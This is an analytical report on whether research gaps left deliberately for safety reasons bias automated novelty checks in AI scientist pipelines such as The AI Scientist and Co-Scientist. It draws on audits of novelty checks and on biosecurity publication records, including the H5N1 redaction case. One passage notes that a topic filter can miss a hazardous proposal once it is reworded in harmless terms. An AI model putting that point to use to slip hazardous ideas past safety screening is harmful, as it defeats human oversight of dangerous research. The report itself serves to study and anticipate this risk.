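# Are deliberate research gaps common enough to bias automated novelty scoring?

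## What is a deliberate research gap, and why might a novelty score misread one?

Automated novelty scoring uses software to estimate how far a proposed research idea departs from published work. It matters mostly in AI scientist pipelines, which generate research ideas, filter them and sometimes carry out the work, with little human help. Such a pipeline can produce far more ideas than anyone could test, so it needs a way to drop those that somebody has already tried. It usually searches the scientific literature for close matches and counts an idea as new if it finds none.

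A search may find no papers on an idea because nobody thought of it or nobody had the money to pursue it. But people may also have thought of it, judged the work too dangerous to do or to publish, and left it alone. A novelty score based on missing papers will be higher in all of these cases. How much harm this does depends on how many gaps in the literature are deliberate, and on whether novelty scoring tends to select them.

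### Where the novelty check sits

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a pipeline that runs from first idea to finished manuscript. A language model first builds an archive of ideas in a branch of machine learning that the user chooses, giving each idea a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. The system then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any idea that too closely resembles existing work. For the remaining ideas, it writes and runs code, drafts a paper and passes the draft to an automated reviewer. The team sent three manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. That threshold was modest, since the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions.

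The novelty check compares an idea with earlier papers and returns a novelty score or a pass or fail verdict. In The AI Scientist, it comes after the steps that use few resources and before those that use many. The more open-ended version of the system also queries literature databases "to identify knowledge gaps", so missing papers influence which ideas it proposes as well as which ones it keeps.

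With Google's Co-Scientist, people run the experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes how a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and several agents then work on it. Each agent is an instance of Gemini, Google's language model, with its own instructions. Some propose hypotheses, some criticise them, and one runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and selects the winners for refinement. The default criteria include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety.

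*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint on the same system, describes how the reviewing agent judges novelty. The agent first discards plainly flawed or unoriginal hypotheses without doing any search. In a fuller review, it then searches the literature, summarises what is already known and judges novelty against that. The system checks safety separately, both for the scientist's goal and for each hypothesis. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *Co-Scientist* (2026), mentions custom classifiers that flag unethical research goals. Such safeguards are topic filters, meaning keyword lists, classifiers, model refusals or review steps that block ideas on hazardous subjects.

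Both designs are fairly typical. Liu, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 17 pipelines in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026). They report that pipelines that generate ideas almost always include a novelty check, and that its result determines which ideas receive computing time and human attention. Some checks, such as The AI Scientist's, reject ideas outright. Others, such as Co-Scientist's, supply a score or comment that feeds into a wider judgement.

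### What makes a gap deliberate

A research gap is a question or combination of ideas about which little or nothing has been openly published. A gap is deliberate if it exists because people judged the work too dangerous to do, publish or share. Much of the debate about such judgements concerns dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. People can make the same judgement about research in computer security or AI.

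Deliberate gaps differ in how much unpublished work has been done on the question. In the simplest kind, researchers saw where a line of inquiry led and chose another, so no result exists anywhere, and a pipeline that took up the question would be the first to answer it.

In the second kind of gap, somebody did the work and kept it secret. The results sit in a company's files or a government archive, where a literature search can't find them. Co-Scientist's developers ran a harmless test that resembles this case. A research group had worked out how certain mobile genetic elements come to be found in many species of bacteria but had not yet published the finding. Gottweis and colleagues report that the system received a one-page brief and two older papers, and within two days it proposed the same mechanism as its top-ranked hypothesis. The scientists had already framed the right question for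 it, and it could draw on decades of open work. The finding was also unpublished only because the paper was still in peer review. Even so, the system's top-ranked idea was one that scientists had already worked out, and the same could happen with a result kept secret for safety.

The third kind is a published paper from which the authors or editors have withheld the method or some of the data behind a result. Its effect on a novelty check could go either way. A check that compares whole proposals with titles and abstracts may find the paper, treat the subject as covered and reject the idea, which would be the right outcome by chance. Liu and colleagues' own check splits a proposal into separate claims about its problem, method, resources and results, and compares each with claims from earlier abstracts. Such a check might treat the withheld method as the proposal's one new contribution. This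 is an inference from the check's design, as none of their four test sets concerns hazardous work.

Most gaps presumably have other causes. Some come from ordinary neglect, when a subject lacks money, interest, tools or attention but nobody has decided to avoid it. Others come from political or legal avoidance, which is a decision made for reasons other than danger. A researcher may drop a subject because a ministry dislikes it, a privacy rule closes off the data, or a patent makes the work pointless. Deliberate and legal gaps can be hard to tell apart when a law forbids an experiment. The gap is deliberate if legislators feared a disaster and legal if they morally disapproved, but they may have had both motives. Few people publish their reasons for leaving a subject alone, so even specialists find it hard to sort gaps by cause afterward.

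### Two subjects, one score

A hypothetical case shows how a novelty score could misread a deliberate gap. Suppose that half the garden gates in some country carry the same padlock, the Tarn, and that four papers describe how the maker builds it. Nobody has studied how its spring wears in sea air, because no funder has been interested in garden gates. Nobody has studied how to open it without a key either, but that gap is deliberate. At a trade meeting twenty years ago, several locksmiths realised that a quick method probably exists and agreed, without writing anything down, to leave the matter alone until the maker changed the design.

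A pipeline now proposes both studies. For each one, the literature search returns the same four papers, none a close match, and the proposal scores nine out of ten for novelty. Only the agreement among the locksmiths distinguishes the two studies, and a better search engine would not help because the agreement does not appear in any paper.

Experienced researchers may know that their colleagues chose to avoid a subject, which an automated system could miss. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own system, which has little access to failed experiments because they often go unpublished. Experienced scientists may know of these failures and use that knowledge to decide what to pursue.

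A topic filter might flag a proposal to open locks without keys, since that sounds like burglary, but the filter would be less useful if the proposal were described as a study of how a lock's pins respond to vibration.

An experiment designed for another purpose gives some evidence for the mechanism. Liu and colleagues rewrote each of 95 published AI papers four ways, producing 380 proposals that looked new. They then ran several novelty checks on the proposals against small fixed pools of earlier papers. The check from The AI Scientist rejected all 380 when the original paper was in the pool, but only 91 when it was removed. The other 289 were therefore judged new because one paper was missing. Liu and colleagues count that change as correct behaviour, and for their purpose it is, since a novelty check can only use the papers available to it. But removing a paper from the pool also reasonably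 imitates never publishing it, so a check that does well on this test would rate an idea as new even if someone had already done the work and kept it secret.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) give the most direct published statement of the problem in *The Alien Space of Science*. Their method scores each combination of ideas on coherence and availability. Coherence measures whether the parts could plausibly belong together in one paper, and availability measures how well placed existing groups of researchers are to come up with the combination. The method then searches for combinations with high coherence and low availability. In a note on ethics, they warn that availability cannot distinguish combinations nobody has thought of from those a community avoids for ethical or safety reasons. They add that in dual-use fields the avoided ones are "exactly what a low-availability search could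 surface".

Because of this warning, they confine the method to literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk (their own corpus is 16,068 papers on large language models), and they recommend screening the output before release. The warning applies to ordinary novelty checks only by analogy, because availability measures distance from researchers, while those checks measure distance from papers. They also group ethical reasons with safety reasons, which is a wider class than danger alone, and they don't estimate how often either occurs.

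### Rare everywhere, or rare only on average

One can accept all of this and still think it hardly matters. Science leaves a vast number of questions unexamined, nearly all of them for want of time, money or curiosity, so on this view a pipeline that picks among them will seldom choose a deliberate gap. When it does, the subject will probably be one of a few recognisable ones that a topic filter can block. Co-Scientist already reviews safety separately from novelty, so a high novelty score alone does not get a hazardous hypothesis approved. People who want a line of work to stop also tend to argue for it in public, and a literature search can retrieve what they wrote. Finally, most work on AI scientist pipelines so far concerns AI research, as Liu and colleagues note, rather than the biological work that worries people most.

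The opposing view holds that a low overall share of deliberate gaps is misleading, because a pipeline does not pick gaps at random. Many combinations of ideas are missing from the literature because they make no sense, and any plausibility test removes them. A deliberate gap is likely to pass that test, since people who avoid a subject because it is dangerous usually expect the work to succeed. A system that looks for ideas both plausible and absent from the literature would therefore discard many of the harmless gaps and keep the deliberate ones, which would make up a larger share of its selections than of research gaps in general. Topic filters may also perform worst on deliberate gaps, because their designers work from hazards that somebody has already described.

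Neither view belongs to an established camp, and Artiles and colleagues, who come nearest to the second, commit themselves only to the possibility. No published study appears to have measured what share of research gaps are deliberate, or what share of the ideas that pass a novelty check fall into such gaps. The disagreement comes down to four quantities:

- The base rate is the share of deliberate gaps among all gaps, before any scoring or selection.
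- The enrichment factor is how many times likelier a deliberate gap is than an ordinary one to be selected by a novelty check. A value of 1 means that the check has no tendency either way.
- Recall is the share of hazardous ideas that a topic filter catches.
- The false-flag rate is the share of harmless ideas that the filter blocks. It limits how strict a filter can be before it costs more good research than its users will tolerate.

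Suppose, for illustration, that one gap in a thousand is deliberate and the enrichment factor is 20. Of 10,000 ideas that pass the novelty check, about 200 then fall into deliberate gaps. Assume that all of these are hazardous and the rest harmless, and add a topic filter with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-flag rate of 5 per cent. The filter blocks 180 hazardous ideas and about 490 harmless ones, and lets 20 hazardous ideas through. Even after filtering, roughly two in every thousand remaining ideas fall into deliberate gaps, twice the base rate. With an enrichment factor of 2, the same filter would let through about two hazardous ideas.

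## How do automated novelty checks turn missing papers into a score?

The enrichment factor depends on how a novelty check converts an absence of papers into a number or a verdict. Most checks either place an idea on a map of the literature and measure how isolated it is, or search for similar papers and have a language model decide whether any already covers the idea. These two designs respond to different kinds of absence, so a deliberate gap that scores highly under one may fail under the other.

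### Measuring how isolated an idea is

*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and Jiang, 2025) describes a distance-based check called Relative Neighbor Density. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers computed embeddings for about 25.4 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million preprints. The check measures how far apart two texts are in meaning using the cosine distance between their embeddings, which depends on the angle between them.

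To score an idea, the method finds the 100 papers nearest to it. It averages the distances from the idea to its 50 nearest papers and calculates the same average for each of the 100 neighbours. The score is the percentage of neighbours whose average is no larger than the idea's:

D(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50

score = 100 × (number of neighbours n with D(n) ≤ D(idea)) / 100

Here d₁ to d₅₀ are the distances from a text x to its 50 nearest papers. Wang and colleagues call D the "neighbor density", but it is a mean distance, so a larger value means a sparser neighbourhood.

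A made-up example with five neighbours instead of 100 shows the effect of the comparison:

| | Idea in a crowded field | Idea in a thin field |
|---|---|---|
| Idea's mean distance | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Neighbours' mean distances | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 |
| Neighbours no more isolated than the idea | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Score | 80 | 40 |

The idea in the field with few papers is almost twice as far from existing papers as the other idea, but it gets half the score because its nearest papers are also far from other papers.

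Wang and colleagues chose a relative measure because papers cluster more tightly in some fields than in others. They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores above a randomly chosen non-novel one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method reached 0.820 on papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 0.765 on papers from *Nature Medicine*, and 0.795 on a mixture of the two. An older metric, the raw distance to the five nearest papers, did slightly better on NeurIPS (0.856) but fell to 0.362 on the mixture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model given ten retrieved papers, scored 0.813 on NeurIPS and 0.597 on the mixture.

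The novel papers in the test were recent papers from the two venues, and for NeurIPS the team kept only those whose novelty the programme chairs had praised. The non-novel papers were the 99 most cited from earlier years at each venue, including "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models. It counts as non-novel because so many later papers resemble it, which fits the team's definition of novelty as "how extensively similar ideas have been studied". The test therefore shows that the score can detect a large body of follow-up work, but not whether it can distinguish an idea too new to have followers from one that researchers have avoided.

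### Holes in crowded fields

The formula implies that an idea in a hole in a crowded field should score higher than one in a uniformly thin field, though Wang and colleagues do not say this and nobody appears to have tested it on hazardous subjects. To score 100, an idea must be at least as isolated as every one of its 100 neighbours. That is unlikely in a uniformly thin field, where the neighbours are as isolated as the idea, so the idea should score somewhere near the middle of the scale. In a crowded field with a hole in it, papers on the rim have many close neighbours on their other sides, while an idea in the middle of the hole is far from all 50 of its nearest papers.

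If researchers abandon a whole subject because it is dangerous, few papers cover it, and ideas there get ordinary scores. But researchers who publish many papers on a subject while avoiding one experiment may leave a gap, and the missing experiment could score near the top. Deliberate gaps of this second kind seem plausible wherever useful and dangerous work share the same materials and methods. Gaps in heavily studied subjects also have other causes. For example, an experiment may be impossible with current tools, or specialists may consider it pointless.

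An avoided experiment might not show up as a hole at all. Its abstract would share most of its vocabulary with the harmless papers around it, so its embedding might land among them and earn a middling score. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) offers some support for this. It tests whether a paper's novelty score moves in the right direction when the pool of earlier papers changes, using 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. Adding an exact copy of the paper to the pool lowered its Relative Neighbor Density score in 99 per cent of cases, but scattering a quarter of its claims across other papers in the pool lowered the score in only 53 per cent. The method responds much better to overall resemblance than to whether anyone has established a particular claim.

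In the same benchmark, removing the earlier papers that a paper cites raised its Relative Neighbor Density score in 79 per cent of cases, and replacing the whole pool with papers from a distant field raised it in 99 per cent. So a lack of nearby papers raises the score, whatever the reason they are missing. However, the score cannot go above 100, and Liu and Zhai found that the method often gave a paper 100 against both a neighbouring field and a distant one. Once a paper reaches that limit, further isolation cannot raise its score.

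### Searching, then asking a model

Liu and colleagues describe The AI Scientist's search in their audit of novelty checks. A language model writes a query and reads the titles, abstracts, venues, years and citation counts of up to ten results. It has up to ten rounds of this to decide whether the idea is novel. If it has not decided by then, the software treats the idea as not novel and discards it.

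Other pipelines check novelty in ways that change how gaps affect the result. CoI-Agent, which generates ideas by following chains of related papers, runs at most three queries with five results each. Its model rejects an idea only if a retrieved paper is nearly identical, and it returns that paper so that the generator can try again. If the search finds nothing, the idea passes. In The AI Scientist, by contrast, a model's indecision counts against the idea.

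A search can also find nothing because it was done poorly. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) built a check that compares ideas with papers by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. It collects candidate papers by keyword and by matching passages of text, narrows them to 100 using embeddings, and has a language model rank the ten that match best on those four aspects. In a test on 58 ideas that were not novel, the full system recognised about 90 per cent of them, while a version using only keyword search recognised about 5 per cent and called the rest new. Many apparent gaps may therefore be retrieval failures, which would lower the share of deliberate gaps among the ideas that a weak check passes.

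ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own method, checks a proposal claim by claim. A language model extracts one to four claims from the proposal. For each claim, the software retrieves the most similar earlier claims of the same type, at least ten if the pool has that many. A model then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The software converts these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving each successive match half the weight of the one before. This average is the claim's coverage, and the claim's novelty is one minus its coverage. The proposal's score combines the claim scores, weighting claims about the problem most and claims about resources least. A stronger model then reads the claims, matches, ratings and abstracts and makes the final decision.

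Search-based checks may rank ideas in the opposite order from the one Relative Neighbor Density implies. A gap in a crowded field is surrounded by similar papers, and a strict judge may reject an idea there because one of them looks too close. An idea in a thin field has fewer similar papers and should pass more easily. This too is an inference from the designs.

### Whether a warning in the literature helps

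When researchers deliberately leave a topic unstudied, a search can sometimes still find policy papers, ethical reviews and calls for a moratorium on it. It finds none of these if they avoided the topic without publishing anything about that decision, as with the Tarn padlock.

However, a novelty check can retrieve a paper that warns against an experiment and still score the experiment as novel. ClaimNov's rating scale gives a 2 to an earlier claim that shares a topic with the new one but doesn't support the same contribution. A policy paper that argues against an experiment would probably get a 2, since it discusses the work without doing it. If every match gets a 2, coverage is 0.25 and the claim scores 0.75 for novelty. Under the final judge's instructions, "superficial topic overlap" likewise leaves an idea novel. A capable model might notice the warning in the abstract and mention it,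 but the prompt only requires it to judge whether somebody has already done the work.

Relative Neighbor Density doesn't use a model to read papers, so a policy paper can lower a score only by being close to the idea. Because the method averages distances over 50 papers, a few will have little effect. If five commentaries at a distance of 0.10 displaced five technical papers at 0.25, the idea's mean distance would fall by only 0.015. Some commentaries may not even be in the database. Wang and colleagues kept only the 25.4 million of their 36 million PubMed records that had both a title and an abstract, and letters and opinion pieces often have no abstract.

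### The audit of October 2026

Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks, a baseline modelled on the OpenNovelty system, and ClaimNov on 1,060 AI research proposals. Each check received a proposal and a fixed pool of earlier papers. The language-model checks all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Its training data ended before March 2026, the cutoff that separated "earlier" papers from "later" ones.

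The proposals came in four sets. The first contained Liu and colleagues' 400 disguised rewrites of published papers, 380 of which had usable pools. The second contained 160 proposals from papers whose reviewers had complained that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. For the third, a language model generated 3,000 ideas from recent papers, and the team kept 400 that contained at least one contribution absent from the earlier literature but present in papers published after the cutoff. The fourth contained 100 proposals that each combined one of these ideas with a contribution from an existing paper.

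The source-removal test compares a check's verdicts on the disguised papers before and after the original paper is removed from the pool. The wrongful rejection rate is the share of later-realized ideas that a check rejects, since those rejections would have stopped work that researchers went on to do.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected with the original in the pool (of 380) | Disguised papers rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-realized ideas wrongly rejected |
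|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style baseline | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

AutoResearchClaw and ScholarEval avoided wrongful rejections because they rejected almost nothing. The filter by Si and colleagues, from a study comparing ideas by language models with ideas by human researchers, had the opposite fault. It rejected every disguised paper when the originals were available and nearly all of them after the originals were gone, presumably because related papers remained.

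If removing a paper has the same effect as withholding its results, ClaimNov and CoI-Agent, which did best on this test, would pass nearly all ideas whose results someone has withheld. The filter by Si and colleagues would reject most of these ideas, but only because it rejects most ideas of any kind.

Several of these numbers have caveats. ResearchAgent normally rates an idea's originality from 1 to 5 and uses the rating to revise the idea, not to reject it. Liu and colleagues imposed the rule that a rating of 3 or below meant rejection. ClaimNov's developers measured its low rate themselves. The labels are also uncertain because a language model decided which ideas were new. When people checked 45 of the later-realized ideas, they confirmed only 28, or an estimated 60 per cent of the full set after weighting. The broad pattern still holds for those 28 ideas, of which The AI Scientist v1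 rejected 11, the filter by Si and colleagues 24, ClaimNov two and CoI-Agent none.

A more basic limit is that the set of later-realized ideas includes only those that somebody chose to pursue and publish. It is therefore a sample of ordinary gaps just before they closed, and it can't show how a check treats ideas that people avoid.

### From verdict to selection

The wrongful rejection rate nevertheless limits the enrichment factor, because even a check that passes all deliberate gaps can favour them only to the extent that it rejects ordinary ones. The AI Scientist v1 passes 48.2 per cent of the later-realized ideas. If these stand in for ordinary gaps, a deliberate gap can be at most 1 / 0.482, or about 2.1, times as likely to pass as an ordinary one. The same calculation gives a maximum of 1.04 for CoI-Agent, 1.02 for ClaimNov, and 25 for the filter by Si and colleagues, which passes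 only 4 per cent. The real factors could be much lower or even below 1.

An accurate pass-or-fail check therefore cannot raise the share of deliberate gaps much, because it passes almost every new idea. The enrichment factor can be large only if some stage selects a few ideas from many. For example, a pipeline that keeps the top 1 per cent of ideas by novelty score could in principle have a factor of up to 100.

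The effect of a novelty check depends on what the pipeline does with the result, and the survey in the appendix to Liu and colleagues' audit shows that practice varies. The AI Scientist v1, CoI-Agent, Co-Scientist's first review and the filter by Si and colleagues discard ideas that fail. Other systems rank ideas. Robin, a system for biological discovery, compares candidates in pairs on five criteria, including novelty. It discards nothing and lets people choose the laboratory experiments. AI-Researcher has a model pick the most novel of five ideas and drops the other four, which allows a factor of up to five from that step alone. In the remaining systems, the result is mostly advice. The AI Scientist v2 turns what it finds into a paragraph on related work for a person to read, and AutoResearchClaw recommends whether to proceed, differentiate or abort, but does not block anything.

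A few pipelines revise an idea when it does poorly on the check. SciMON, an idea generator, rewrites an idea until its similarity to earlier ones falls below a threshold. Repeated rewriting could move ideas toward empty parts of the literature, and the ceiling calculated from a single verdict would not apply. This may seldom matter with a lenient check, which sends few ideas back. In a small trial by Liu and colleagues with 40 starting ideas, CoI-Agent's check sent back one on the first attempt and ClaimNov sent back three.

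None of the outputs listed in the survey includes a reason for missing literature. They consist of verdicts, scores, rankings, similar papers and comments on the idea. A model could mention in its comments that researchers have avoided a subject, but no system has a field for that information, and nothing later in the pipeline uses it as part of the novelty judgement. (Safety steps, where pipelines have them, are separate.)

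### How far experts and automated judges agree

The audit tests checks against publication records. Ratings from working scientists cover more fields and are less encouraging. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. The 6,749 who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the idea was true, and willingness to adopt it.

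Three automated judges then rated ideas by the same rules. None correlated with the scientists above 0.35 on any quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they tended to rate everything slightly above the middle. Asked which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel, the best of the three, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, was right 43 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Bao and colleagues found that pairs of human reviewers at academic conferences agreed on which of two submissions was better 61 per cent of the time. A smaller model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69 per cent on novelty in biology and 64 per cent in social science. The three judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that general ability is not enough without training on expert judgement.

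Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of novelty. Liu and Zhai compared eight checks with the novelty scores that reviewers gave to conference papers in 2022 and 2023. Relative Neighbor Density did slightly worse than chance, with AUROC values of 0.42 and 0.44 for two kinds of novelty. Only one check did well, but its results barely changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the literature it had retrieved with literature retrieved for an unrelated paper, so it seems to have been scoring quality from the abstract. Reviewers had done something similar, since they almost always accepted the papers they rated highly for novelty and rejected the ones they rated poorly.

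In a study by Shahid and colleagues, two experts rated the novelty of ideas by comparing them with a set of retrieved papers, but sometimes also relied on their wider knowledge of the field. To make the ratings more consistent, the team ran a second round in which the experts judged only from the supplied papers and chose between two categories instead of three. Agreement rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. The team then used the resulting labels as examples for the automated check. Any awareness that researchers avoid certain subjects would be part of the knowledge the experts had to set aside, so a check trained this way cannot learn it.

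### Whether the noise hides the bias

If a check wrongly rejects half of all new ideas and its verdicts barely match those of experts, its choices may be close to random. Random choices would not favour deliberate gaps, so one might expect errors this large to remove any preference for these rare gaps.

Random error weakens a preference but doesn't cancel it. Suppose the novelty scores of ordinary gaps follow a bell curve, those of deliberate gaps average one standard deviation higher, and a pipeline selects the top 1 per cent. Deliberate gaps are then about nine times as likely as ordinary gaps to be selected. Adding random error with twice the spread of the original scores reduces that ratio to about three, and error with five times the spread reduces it to about 1.7. The ratio would fall to 1 only if the check ignored the literature completely.

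The errors are also not purely random. Rejecting undecided cases by default pushes verdicts toward rejection, and a strict check probably rejects ideas that closely resemble existing work more often than ideas that don't. Averaging the scores of several checks would not remove a bias they share, because they search much the same literature and miss the same unpublished work. Bao and colleagues report a related result from a simulation of research fields that rely on AI, where greater output reduces the studies' independent errors but a bias common to all the studies "never averages away".

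Noise matters more when testing whether the preference exists. Suppose a check passes 50 per cent of ordinary gaps and 60 per cent of deliberate ones. By a standard calculation, a study with plenty of ordinary gaps for comparison would need about 200 deliberate gaps for a good chance of detecting the difference. If random error narrows the pass rates to 50 and 55 per cent, the study would need about 800. At the illustrative base rate of one in a thousand, finding 800 deliberate gaps in a random sample would take 800,000 ideas. A study could instead create artificial gaps by removing papers. At the same rate, the audit's 1,060 proposals would contain about one deliberate gap. They probably contained none, because Liu and colleagues built them from published papers and from ideas that other researchers soon published.

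## How often do reviewers judge research too dangerous to fund or publish?

Nobody has counted deliberate gaps, but journals and funders have kept some count of the research that worried them. These counts are very low, and they are the best evidence for the view that deliberate gaps are rare.

Most of this reviewing began after the September 2001 terrorist attacks and the anthrax letters that followed in the United States. In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Later that year a National Academies report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved a security review before they began, including any that would make a pathogen easier to transmit or a vaccine useless. In 2004 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises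 it on such research.

### What journals and funders have counted

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gathered figures that journals and funders had released over the following decade. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported two more screens by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out medical research.

| Reviewer | Material | Flags | Refusals on security grounds |
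|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | 16,000 manuscripts, after the 2003 agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | Grant applications to the end of 2006 | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | Grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | 2 | 0 |
| NIH | 381 outside projects using dangerous agents, early 2012 | 10 | Not reported |
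| NIH | 404 in-house projects using dangerous agents, early 2012 | 0 | 0 |
| NIH | 3,444 progress summaries, 2009 | About 100 | Not reported |
| NIH | 734 research registrations, 2004–2008 | About 12 | None dangerous on closer review |

Editors at the microbiology journals gave extra scrutiny to about two manuscripts in 10,000, and editors at Nature's publisher flagged about four. If the 74,000 submissions resemble biology papers in general, the lack of rejections among them implies a true rate below roughly one in 25,000, with 95 per cent confidence. NIH flagged larger shares in three of its four reviews, but the outside projects already used dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the last two screens presumably caught many doubtful cases on a first pass. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, turned down both later applications, but only because the science was weak.

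Low counts might mean that editors weren't looking. Harris (2016), in testimony to a National Academies committee, cited a 2011 survey of 127 journal editors. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and only 11 said their journal had a written policy. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one, though nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider such threats. Nightingale (2015) notes in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* that none of the editors had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone.

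Holtcamp describes a separate survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 responded. Twelve of those had a written dual-use policy, and nine had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without ever hearing the term "dual use", and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant two methods of peer review.

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 16 microbiology journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the journals automatically scan manuscripts for dangerous agents and other worrying phrases, and people also assess them against a set of questions about misuse. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes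 current and former members of the biosecurity board.

There are a few exceptions elsewhere. Nightingale reports that an editor at a 2008 meeting described rejecting two manuscripts, one on smallpox and one on anthrax, after she and the authors failed to resolve her journal's concerns. The smallpox paper later appeared in another publication, so the two rejections left at most one gap.

In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin decided to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish their two papers without the sequence. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. But *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) mentions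 that editors had "on several occasions" persuaded authors to cut or change details. An editor's private request may leave no public record, which could explain the disagreement.

The biosecurity board had reviewed only six manuscripts by July 2016, according to Harris. Four of them, including two on the 1918 flu virus and one on smallpox genomes, were published with fairly minor advice from the board. The other two caused an international dispute.

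### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams submitted papers on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. H5N1 seldom infects people, but by the World Health Organization's figures it kills about 60 per cent of the people it infects. Others dispute this number because it leaves out infected people who never see a doctor.

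The US government asked the biosecurity board for advice, and in late 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) attributes the vote mainly to fear of deliberate misuse, a risk the board thought outweighed any benefit for vaccines, treatments or the monitoring of wild birds. Laboratory accidents were a secondary concern. Neither journal had a legal duty to comply, but both agreed, as did the researchers. In return, *Science* asked the government for a written plan to give the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

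Soon afterwards, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop work on H5N1 transmission for 60 days. They later extended the pause, and Rappert describes it as lasting a year.

The plan to redact the papers lasted only a few months. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and Fouchier's after further changes, with members split 12 to 6 on one of these decisions. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

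Officially, the board changed its mind because new information made the work look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful to public health. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had also proved unworkable, because there was no good international mechanism for sharing the redacted details and no agency wanted the job. Another member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation. Harris adds that the board and the World Health Organization worried that restricting the results might undermine a recent agreement between countries to share flu virus samples.

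American policy made partial publication difficult too. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) explains that a 1985 presidential directive recognises only open publication and classification, and that editors have almost always published such papers in full. A decision to publish therefore doesn't mean that reviewers thought the work was safe, because they may have had no practical way to hold part of it back.

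For a novelty check, the outcome matters more than the reasons. For about half a year, a literature search could not have found the two studies' results in a journal, even though the work was finished. A search can now find both papers, so a competent check should treat the experiments as done.

The case also moved scrutiny to an earlier stage. The Congressional Research Service (2012) concluded that it had exposed flaws in how federal bodies weighed scientific benefits against security. A March 2012 policy required US agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. If researchers could not agree on an acceptable plan to reduce the risks, an agency could ask them to redact their papers, or it could classify the work or stop funding it. A later National Academies report records that the White House went further in October 2014 and paused funding for certain experiments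 that give pathogens new abilities. Such a pause can stop a whole class of experiments without any journal rejecting a manuscript.

### What open preprints contain

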